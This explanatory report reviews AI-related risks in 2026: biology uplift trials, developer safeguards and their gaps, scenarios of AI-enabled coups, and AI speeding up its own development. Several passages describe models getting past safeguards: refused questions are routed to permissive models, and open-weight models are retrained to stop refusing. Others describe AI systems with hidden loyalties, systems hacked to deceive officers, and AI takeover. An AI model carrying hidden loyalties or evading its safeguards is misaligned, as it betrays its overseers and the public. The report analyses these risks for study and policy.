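The best evidence on laboratory work comes from Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled how to build a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

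The models included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. The researchers added GPT-5 in August. They used versions without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, so refusals don't explain the results.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, though even that gap could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

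The trial makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

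The trial's participants had an easier task than an attacker would, because they had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain any materials, and never had to join the separate tasks into one project. But the trial may also have understated what AI can do, because many participants used AI poorly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a physical technique by watching someone do it.

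### Is laboratory skill the bottleneck?

Many biologists think the hard part of their work is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and struggle to put into words. If they are right, written advice makes little difference, however good it gets. The trial seemed to support this view, since models that beat experts on written tests did not help novices finish the work.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' conversations and notebooks and found another explanation for part of the failure. In one task, participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, which they could do entirely at a computer. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group requested the correct pieces but only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which made the hands-on work look like the main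 obstacle.

The notebooks showed that many of the 56 requested both right and wrong pieces, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41%. The models often gave bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions.

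The 41% figure is probably too high for novices in general, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab, and it covers only one of the three core tasks. But the reanalysis weakens the claim that the trial measured a fixed limit on what advice can do. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described a study with more advanced models as future work.

Other critics doubt that tacit knowledge was ever much of a barrier. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so a lack of experience is weak protection. Brent and McKelvey (2025) point in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His success with chemicals is weak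 evidence of how often people would succeed with viruses, and the many who tried something similar and gave up are much harder to count.

The trial offers better evidence for both sides. More than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells, a skill researchers had expected them to need a teacher to learn. But far fewer people than expected completed the DNA assembly and virus production tasks. "Tacit knowledge" covers many skills, and some are evidently much easier to learn alone than others.

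AI agents could also do some of the work themselves. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that agents did better than the median expert on some tasks in DNA design and laboratory automation. If a machine handles the samples, the user needs less manual skill. But most people would have to rent an automated laboratory from a company, which could check who its customers are and what they are making.

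The trial is good evidence that chatbots in mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence about the models of late 2026. No one knows how much more those models help in a real laboratory, and repeating the trial would be the most direct way to find out. Such trials lag behind the technology, according to METR. This one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

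### What developers cannot rule out

Developers no longer claim that their models are too weak to help someone cause mass casualties. Anthropic uses two thresholds for this risk. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the second if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new type of such weapon.

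As a precaution, Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as if it had crossed the first threshold, because it can't confidently show otherwise. It has not found that novices can now build weapons. Anthropic judges that the model has not crossed the second threshold, because the model rarely produces original ideas, has poor strategic judgement and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. Biology experts gave the model's help a median score of two on a scale from zero to four, meaning that it saved them meaningful time.

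When Anthropic released the earlier Mythos 5 in June 2026, it said the decision on the second threshold was much less clear than for previous models and that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Trained people may benefit from AI before novices do. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried them forward. Another exercise, about defending crops against an invented disease, paired biologists with people skilled at using AI. The graders couldn't reliably tell the teams with a plant disease specialist from those with a general microbiologist, and seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. If AI can give a general biologist a specialist's knowledge, more people will be able to attempt an attack, even if complete beginners still fail.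 However, there are far fewer trained biologists than novices, and presumably very few biologists want to cause a pandemic.

### Safeguards, and models without them

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and run classifiers, which are separate programs that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. Anthropic also pays outsiders to report weaknesses, responds quickly to new ways of getting round its filters, vets researchers who need an exemption, and guards its models' trained parameters against theft. It considers the remaining risk of catastrophe low but not negligible.

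Five cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 show how well its filters, called classifiers, limit help with dangerous biology. One researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on a dangerous form of bird flu. Classifiers block such work on stronger models, so the researcher had to use two of the weakest models, and Anthropic judged that their help was mainly clerical. But in another case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on a family of dangerous viruses in about an hour. The classifier allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The same knowledge could help someone trying to make a virus more dangerous, and no filter can determine a user's intentions from a technical question. Anthropic concludes that it should offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked.

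None of this shows that anyone was building a weapon. Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm. The biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz says in *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) that they may have hidden their identities simply because they wanted the best tools and could not get them legally in their countries. Gounder also notes that no American law required Anthropic to build the classifier or publish the cases.

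A safeguard on one company's model does less to prevent misuse when people can get similar help from another model. In one of the five cases, the operators of a platform for scientists set it up to send a competitor's more permissive model the questions that Claude would refuse. Open-weight models make the problem worse, because users can retrain them to stop refusing and run them on their own computers, where no developer can monitor a conversation or close an account. These models trail the best closed models by months rather than years. METR argues that a company can sensibly release a model first and tighten its safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, but only if it can reverse the release, which it can't do with an open-weight model.

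Specialised biological models, which work with genetic sequences or proteins instead of conversation, raise a similar concern. In August 2026, a Stanford team reported using one to design a synthetic virus not found in nature. Researchers quoted by Bettelheim and Owens warn that developers often release such models without basic safety checks.

### What forecasters expect

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several new abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. At a constant yearly rate, that would raise the risk over a decade from about 3% to 14%.

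Most participants did not expect AI to beat humans on the virology test until after 2030, but it had already done so, according to a news story carried by Wish Pittsburgh. The experts' 1.5% risk estimate depended on what they imagined such a score would mean for real attacks. The laboratory trial later showed that a high score meant less than many people had assumed, so the estimate may not describe the current risk.

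In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of that trial. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would finish the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the result, and their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

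| Forecast | Event | Starting yearly risk | If AI helps more | Assumed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* | Human-caused epidemic, 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% | AI matches top virologists on a test, among other abilities |
| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak, 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | 0.7% | 25% of novices with AI finish the core tasks, and 5% without |
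| GovAI | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker | 0.15% | 1.0% | 10 percentage points more science graduates can make a complex virus, and AI helps plan attacks |

In all the forecasts, more capable AI would raise the risk several times over or at least double it, but the risk in any single year would still be small. The forecasts are less useful for measuring misuse, because Parry and colleagues count laboratory accidents as human-caused, so only part of their 0.3% comes from deliberate attacks. Their respondents also disagreed widely, which the median doesn't show. The middle half of the first set of answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

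Experts thought that two measures together would undo almost all of the increase in risk from AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Governments would require the most capable models to stay closed and resist attempts to get round their safeguards, and would make DNA suppliers screen their customers and orders. The first measure fails once an equally capable open-weight model is available, but the second would still work because an attacker needs materials whichever model they use.

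After learning from the trial that they had expected too much of AI in the laboratory, Parry and colleagues' forecasters predicted modest gains, with 7% of novices using AI finishing the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. The earlier panel had expected too little of AI on the virology test.

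## How AI could help a few people take or keep power

Nobody takes over a country alone, because a ruler needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to apply the law and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them can refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this limit on power, even in an established democracy. The paper is about future systems that outdo the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking and planning political strategy.

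### The people a ruler depends on

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, or over three a year. Coup attempts are rare in mature democracies, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Anyone planning a coup has to recruit many people, any of whom might refuse or warn somebody.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a coup needs 200 officers, and each has a 2% chance of refusing and exposing the plan. If they decide independently, the chance that all 200 go along is 0.98^200, or about 2%. If AI does the work of 180 of them, the plotters need only 20 people, and the chance rises to 0.98^20, or about 67%. Real officers watch one another, and coups often succeed by convincing everyone that the outcome is already settled. The risk that someone refuses is therefore a weaker check on a coup than the 2% figure implies, but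 that check still depends on the plotters needing people's cooperation.

AI could gradually remove a leader's need for other people's cooperation. A government or army might first give AI systems work that people used to do, for ordinary reasons such as cost or fear of a rival. As its staff shrinks, fewer people see the orders and fewer can delay, leak or refuse them. If the leader then gets the systems to obey even when the law forbids it, no one else has to consent to an illegal order. After a takeover, strikes would lose their force because AI could do the strikers' work, and the leader could eventually replace even the people who supported the coup. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies would also have less reason to keep its citizens prosperous, as is already true of some oil-rich governments.

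Automation alone doesn't lead to a few people taking or keeping power. A lot depends on whether the automated systems follow the law or the leader when the two conflict. Developers could build systems that refuse illegal orders, and a system that refused every time would be a better safeguard than a conscript who might obey out of fear.

### Loyal systems, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Forethought identifies three things that would make coups easier. One is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to a single leader. This could happen without anyone plotting it. In one scenario from Forethought's paper, an army under pressure from a rival buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody decides which takes priority. Writing a good rule for a constitutional crisis is also hard, because the authorities themselves disagree about what is legal.

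An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an army or a ministry while working for someone else. The most likely culprit is the head of an AI company, who could order the company's AI systems to build the loyalty into the next generation. That generation could pass it on to its successors, until some of them were running weapons. Inspectors who tested the weapons at purchase would be looking for something that entered the software years earlier.

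The last is exclusive access to the strongest systems. If everyone had equally good AI, different groups could keep one another in check. But training costs are rising, so fewer companies can compete, and developers have good reasons to restrict access to their most dangerous models. Davidson and his co-authors estimate that if AI matched the human brain's efficiency by 2030, a company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies. A few executives or officials might have all of them working on their plans while everyone else used much weaker systems.

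These advantages reinforce one another. For instance, exclusive access to the best AI researchers would make a hidden loyalty easier to insert and harder for outsiders to find.

### A president, a general and a chief executive

A head of state would need less secrecy than anyone else trying to seize power. The president of the United States is already commander-in-chief, which is a reasonable argument for making military AI obey presidential orders. A president could also replace officials in bodies meant to check presidential power, such as an electoral commission, and demand private access to the best AI systems on national security grounds. Those systems could find legal loopholes, plan campaigns and identify opponents to prosecute. The takeover could look lawful for a long time, since it might not involve soldiers until the end.

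A general has fewer legal powers but more direct access to weapons. If AI-controlled forces obeyed their commander without question, the general could order them to take the capital. AI could also aid a coup without an automated army. In another Forethought scenario, most officers rely on the same AI adviser for strategy, and a few of them hack it so that it tells the others the coup has already won broad support. A general would find it harder to build a hidden loyalty into an AI system without help from inside the company that made it.

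The head of an AI company who wanted to seize power would have no army. They could replace employees with obedient AI, use it to plant hidden loyalties in the company's AI systems, and wait for governments to buy those systems. With a large enough lead in AI, the company could instead build robot factories for ordinary business and then switch them to making weapons.

| Route | What it needs | Does it exist in late 2026? |
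|---|---|---|
| President replaces officials with loyal AI | AI that can run government offices with little help | Partly: AI does much office work, but officials still run governments |
| President or general commands loyal AI forces | Robots and drones that replace soldiers in large numbers | No: AI mostly helps people choose targets |
| General or president hacks military AI | Hacking ability far beyond the defenders', and an army that depends on AI | Partly: strong hacking models exist, but not an army of that kind |
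| Company head plants hidden loyalties | Secret aims that survive inspection and pass to later models | Only crude demonstrations are public |
| Company head builds a secret army | Automated weapons research and factories | No |

The closest case to exclusive access so far is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from the public. There is no sign that anyone used the model to gain political power. Still, a private company decided who could use a tool of military value, and no law specified how it should choose.

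### What states already do

A state's ability to watch its people used to depend on how many watchers it could employ. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff for some 16 million inhabitants, not counting informants. Software can do part of that work. For its report *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that police in Xinjiang used. The system behind the app pooled personal data, flagged people for behaviour such as using too much electricity, and prompted officers to investigate them.

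That system still needed many officers, and it came before chatbots that can read and summarise almost anything. A hacktivist in Anthropic's misuse report made tens of millions of leaked records searchable in a month, which shows how little labour such a project now takes. Forethought adds that governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use. With cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce every minor law against every opponent, and each prosecution might be legal.

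Armies have also adopted AI quickly. In March 2026 the Pentagon gave long-term status to the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines images, sensor data and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. The commentary *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) says Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that the system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. The military says humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026). Many teams would have worked in parallel, so the pace doesn't prove that their checks were careless, but it leaves little time to reconsider a strike.

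On 28 February, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. The officials cited flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI as factors. The headline blames AI alone, which goes further than those findings.

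Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). Both accounts could be right. Software that works as designed will still produce a bad target from an old photograph, and analysts who once spent hours on the same work might have noticed the school. Outsiders can't tell how much the AI contributed without seeing the review.

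In response, Central Command, which runs American military operations in the region, tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). That may well help, since software is good at detecting outdated images. But there is little evidence that AI targeting protects civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) looked at early use of Maven in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose after its introduction. The rise doesn't show that the software caused the harm, but it counts against the claim that AI had already made strikes safer.

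The Minab strike matters here because, if the reported findings are right, the Pentagon cut the staff who protected civilians while relying more on AI, which left fewer people in a position to object. The strike was not a bid for power, and nothing suggests that anyone meant to hit a school, so it doesn't count as misuse.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon restricted several uses, and in autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

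According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that it had until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Fortune's *Judge* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

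The government had a serious argument, because elected leaders answer to voters for what an army does and a software company does not. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects that a military can't plan properly if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. The Pentagon also worried in a memo that Anthropic could alter its models' safeguards and trained parameters, and might make the models stop working. Taken seriously, this is a fear that the models could have a hidden loyalty to Anthropic.

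Judge Rita Lin found little evidence for that fear. The restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It had no back door into the deployed systems and could not directly see how the military used Claude. Government lawyers conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. She found a real fear of sabotage hard to reconcile with the government's threat to force Anthropic to keep supplying the software.

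A month later, an appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on a separate label, which Hegseth had imposed under a different law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the 2–1 decision. The majority held that the law covers a supplier who might limit how a product works, whatever the supplier's motives, and noted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the next supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

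Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

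The dispute over contract terms was far from a coup, and neither side proposed one, but it tested a safeguard that Forethought recommends. Forethought hoped in its paper that contracts between AI companies and governments would be hard to override, because a government can't change a supplier's terms on its own. In February the government didn't need to change the terms, because it could punish the company that insisted on them and buy from another.

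### Where the argument could fail

A coup using AI-controlled forces can succeed only if an army has first deployed them without adequate safeguards. Armies have strong reasons not to do this, since generals don't want weapons that might obey someone else. Forethought accepts this but argues that war, or the threat of it, would make a foreign enemy seem more urgent than a coup that many people would dismiss as speculation. The events of 2026 partly support that argument. The Pentagon expanded AI targeting during a war and refused to let a supplier rule out autonomous weapons. But it did not give AI control of large forces, and the evidence that it rushed targeting software into use only weakly suggests that it would.

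Davidson and his co-authors also argue that a coup doesn't require a fully automated army, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough. Those coups worked because the plotters kept other troops from intervening. A president with one robot battalion would still face a human army that might fight back, unless hacking or false information kept it in its barracks.

Courts and rivals might stop a leader in time. Lin blocked the government's first measures early in the case, although her final ruling took six months. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the other label while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a war. Judges might act faster against an open seizure of power than in a dispute over contracts. But they tend to defer to the government in a crisis,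 which is when an army is most likely to rush. They also can't rule on a hidden loyalty that nobody has found.

OpenAI took the Pentagon's business, but some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did former judges and retired military officers. Employees who object to their own company's conduct are part of the human check on power, and they will have less influence if AI can do their jobs.

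One group's lead may also be too short to make use of. Even Mythos Preview was only months ahead of rival models at exploiting software flaws. Forethought replies that a leader could extend a temporary lead by buying up chips, sabotaging competitors or lobbying for restrictions on them, and that a government could create a lead of many years by merging all advanced AI work into one project. Faster progress would also make a lead of a few months matter more.

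The length of a technological lead matters most for a chief executive, who has to overpower a state from outside. A president already controls the army and the civil service. If these run on AI loyal to the president, the president doesn't need better technology than everyone else, so competition between companies protects much less against a president than against a chief executive.

It would be a mistake to treat these barriers as independent. Suppose each of three barriers (military safeguards, outside resistance and competition) has a 20% chance of failing. If they fail independently, all three fail together in 0.8% of cases. Now suppose there is a 20% chance of a major war, which raises each barrier's chance of failure to 60%, and that the chance is 10% otherwise. Each barrier still fails 20% of the time overall, but all three now fail together in 4.4% of cases:

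**(0.2 × 0.6³) + (0.8 × 0.1³) = 0.044**

With these invented figures, a shared cause of failure makes the risk that all the barriers fail together more than five times as high, even though no single barrier looks weaker.

A determined leader could also remove the safeguards first. Davidson and his co-authors answer that removing them takes effort and attracts attention, and that many people who would seize power if it were easy would never spend years making it possible. That seems plausible for a chief executive who unexpectedly gains a large technical lead. The argument is less reassuring for heads of state, since Forethought describes leaders who dismantle checks on their power one at a time.

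### Is this as important as an AI takeover?

When the paper came out, Davidson called AI-enabled coups comparable in importance to AI takeover and much more neglected. In both, people build superhuman AI that gets into a position to overpower them and does so, but in a takeover the AI seizes power for itself rather than for a small group.

One reason to take coups as seriously as misaligned AI is that history shows some people want power, while researchers disagree about whether advanced AI will. Solving misalignment wouldn't remove the danger of a coup. Failing to solve it might not prevent one either, because someone could stage a coup with AI that only pretends to be loyal, and then lose power to the AI.

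The two outcomes may not be equally bad, though. A dictatorship in one country leaves other countries free, and past dictators have died or lost their supporters. Forethought argues that a coup in the country that leads in AI could give the new regime control of the world, and that AI could keep the regime's goals in force indefinitely. A coup would be as bad as a permanent takeover by AI only if both happened. Foreign governments, some with nuclear weapons, would have strong reasons to stop one regime from controlling the world, and the paper gives less evidence for world control or permanence than for the coup itself. "Comparable" therefore seems defensible for how likely the two dangers are, but less so for how much harm they would do.

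Davidson's claim that coups are more neglected is stronger for some parts of the problem than for others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has no risk chapter on concentration of power, which supports him. But lawyers, soldiers and civil liberties groups have long worked on executive power and military command, and many of them joined the Anthropic case. The claim is strongest for methods of finding hidden loyalties in AI models, which have no similar history of work behind them.

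Warnings about coups could also help someone stage one. A government worried about a coup by AI executives might decide to run their companies itself. Forethought's scenario of a presidential takeover begins with a head of state who puts all advanced AI development under a new agency in the name of national security. Hegseth's threat to invoke the Defense Production Act showed that officials already had a legal tool in mind for overriding a company's restrictions, although the threat had nothing to do with fears of a coup by executives.

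Davidson and his co-authors try to keep their warning from being used to justify concentrating power. They advise against a single national AI project unless other dangers require it, and want legislators, courts and outside auditors to share any oversight. A leader could still quote the warning and leave out the advice. But withholding the warning would not make anyone safer, because the people best placed to misuse these systems are also the most likely to notice the opportunity without being told.

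## How AI speeds up the development of AI

How fast AI improves affects how long a technological lead lasts and how much time engineers have to understand a system before a better one replaces it. For most of the field's history, that pace depended on how many researchers companies could hire and how many chips they could buy. AI systems now do part of the research, which is an early form of recursive self-improvement. It is much less certain whether this process will keep speeding up.

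### The loop, and the people still in it

Building a new model takes engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. When an existing model does some of this work, the next model arrives sooner or turns out better, and can then do more of the work on its successor.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Claude also runs experiments. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These gains depend on how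 inefficient the starting code is, so real training runs won't speed up nearly as much.

Claude has begun to design experiments too. Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

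People still decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Anthropic tested this kind of judgement on 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, acted as judge and preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. For the best model of November 2025, the figure was 51%. The test favoured the models, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

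OpenAI divides the work in a similar way. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge the ideas and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

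The work that people still do limits how much AI can speed up the development of AI, an example of what computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose people do 10% of the work on a new model at their old speed, and AI does the other 90% twelve times as fast. The project then takes 10% + 7.5% = 17.5% of the original time, so it goes 5.7 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than ten times as fast. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because Claude writes code faster than people can review it. The company now has Claude check every proposed change as well. That eases the bottleneck, but people do less of the checking, which makes it harder for them to follow the results.

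### When the loop speeds up and when it slows down

Better AI researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because the easy ideas go first. Economists' standard model weighs the two effects against each other. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much a company can get out of a fixed set of chips, and let I be all the research anyone has done so far. The model assumes that

**A = I^r**

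The exponent r measures how much software improves as research accumulates. If r is 1, doubling the total amount of research doubles the level of the software. If r is 0.7, the same doubling raises the level by only 62%, and if r is 1.5, it nearly triples the level.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Each time A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research per month. But the next doubling of A also needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last one did. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed shows how long each doubling takes compared with the one before:

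**2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)**

With r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 79% as long as the one before. If the first took six months, five doublings would take about 20 months, and under the formula infinitely many would fit into about 29 months. Nothing can improve without limit, so r would have to fall at some point, but software could get enormously better first. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before, and five doublings would take almost five years if the first again took six months. Automation would still speed up progress a lot at first, but the effect would fade.

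The dividing line is therefore r = 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (a co-author of Forethought's paper on coups) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the feedback could outweigh the diminishing returns. Similarly, some economic models predict that automation could compress many years of progress at the current rate into months, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). But nobody has measured r for fully automated research, because none exists yet. Estimates come from research in which people did most of the thinking, and r may change as a field matures.

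### Experiments need chips

The main objection to this argument is that researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests need computing power, which automation doesn't supply. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If computing power is fixed, doubling the AI labour makes progress only 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. A stricter view is that the speed of research depends only on experiments, so extra labour adds nothing.

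These assumptions greatly change the result. The table shows how long each doubling of A takes as a percentage of the time the previous doubling took.

| What sets the pace of research | r = 1.5 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| AI labour alone | 79% | 135% |
| AI labour and a fixed supply of chips, in Greenblatt's proportions | 108% | 184% |
| A fixed supply of chips alone | 159% | 269% |

With a fixed supply of chips, even r = 1.5 no longer produces a runaway. With Greenblatt's proportions, r would have to exceed 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8, for that to happen.

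Companies buy more chips every year, so the supply isn't fixed. More efficient training methods can also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can test more ideas. But in a runaway, software doubles at ever shorter intervals, and chip factories and power stations can't expand that way. Anthropic accepts that chip production or the electricity grid could limit progress, although it thinks a stall is unlikely.

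### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to AI models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

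A model with a horizon of 27 hours fails half the tasks that would take a person that long, so the figure doesn't mean it can replace an employee for three days. A project of six such tasks would take a person about a month, and a model with a 50% chance at each would complete all six only 1.6% of the time. It could do far better if a person or program caught each failure and made it try again. Catching failures is much easier when the answers can be checked, as they can in the tasks behind the 27-hour figure. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

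Time horizons also can't show why progress is fast. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index of AI capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of models that reason step by step before answering. AI systems doing research can hardly have been responsible, since in March 2024 Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 could manage software tasks of only about four minutes. Anyone who wants to show that AI is speeding up its own development therefore has to rule out other causes, which can almost double the speed of progress.

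### What METR found at Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

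The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, which combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that either the older figures for Anthropic's models were too low or Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than its rivals do.

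Outsiders would have had trouble spotting the change. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the same pace before and after it. The unreleased models are inconsistent with that explanation.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause. It also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life".

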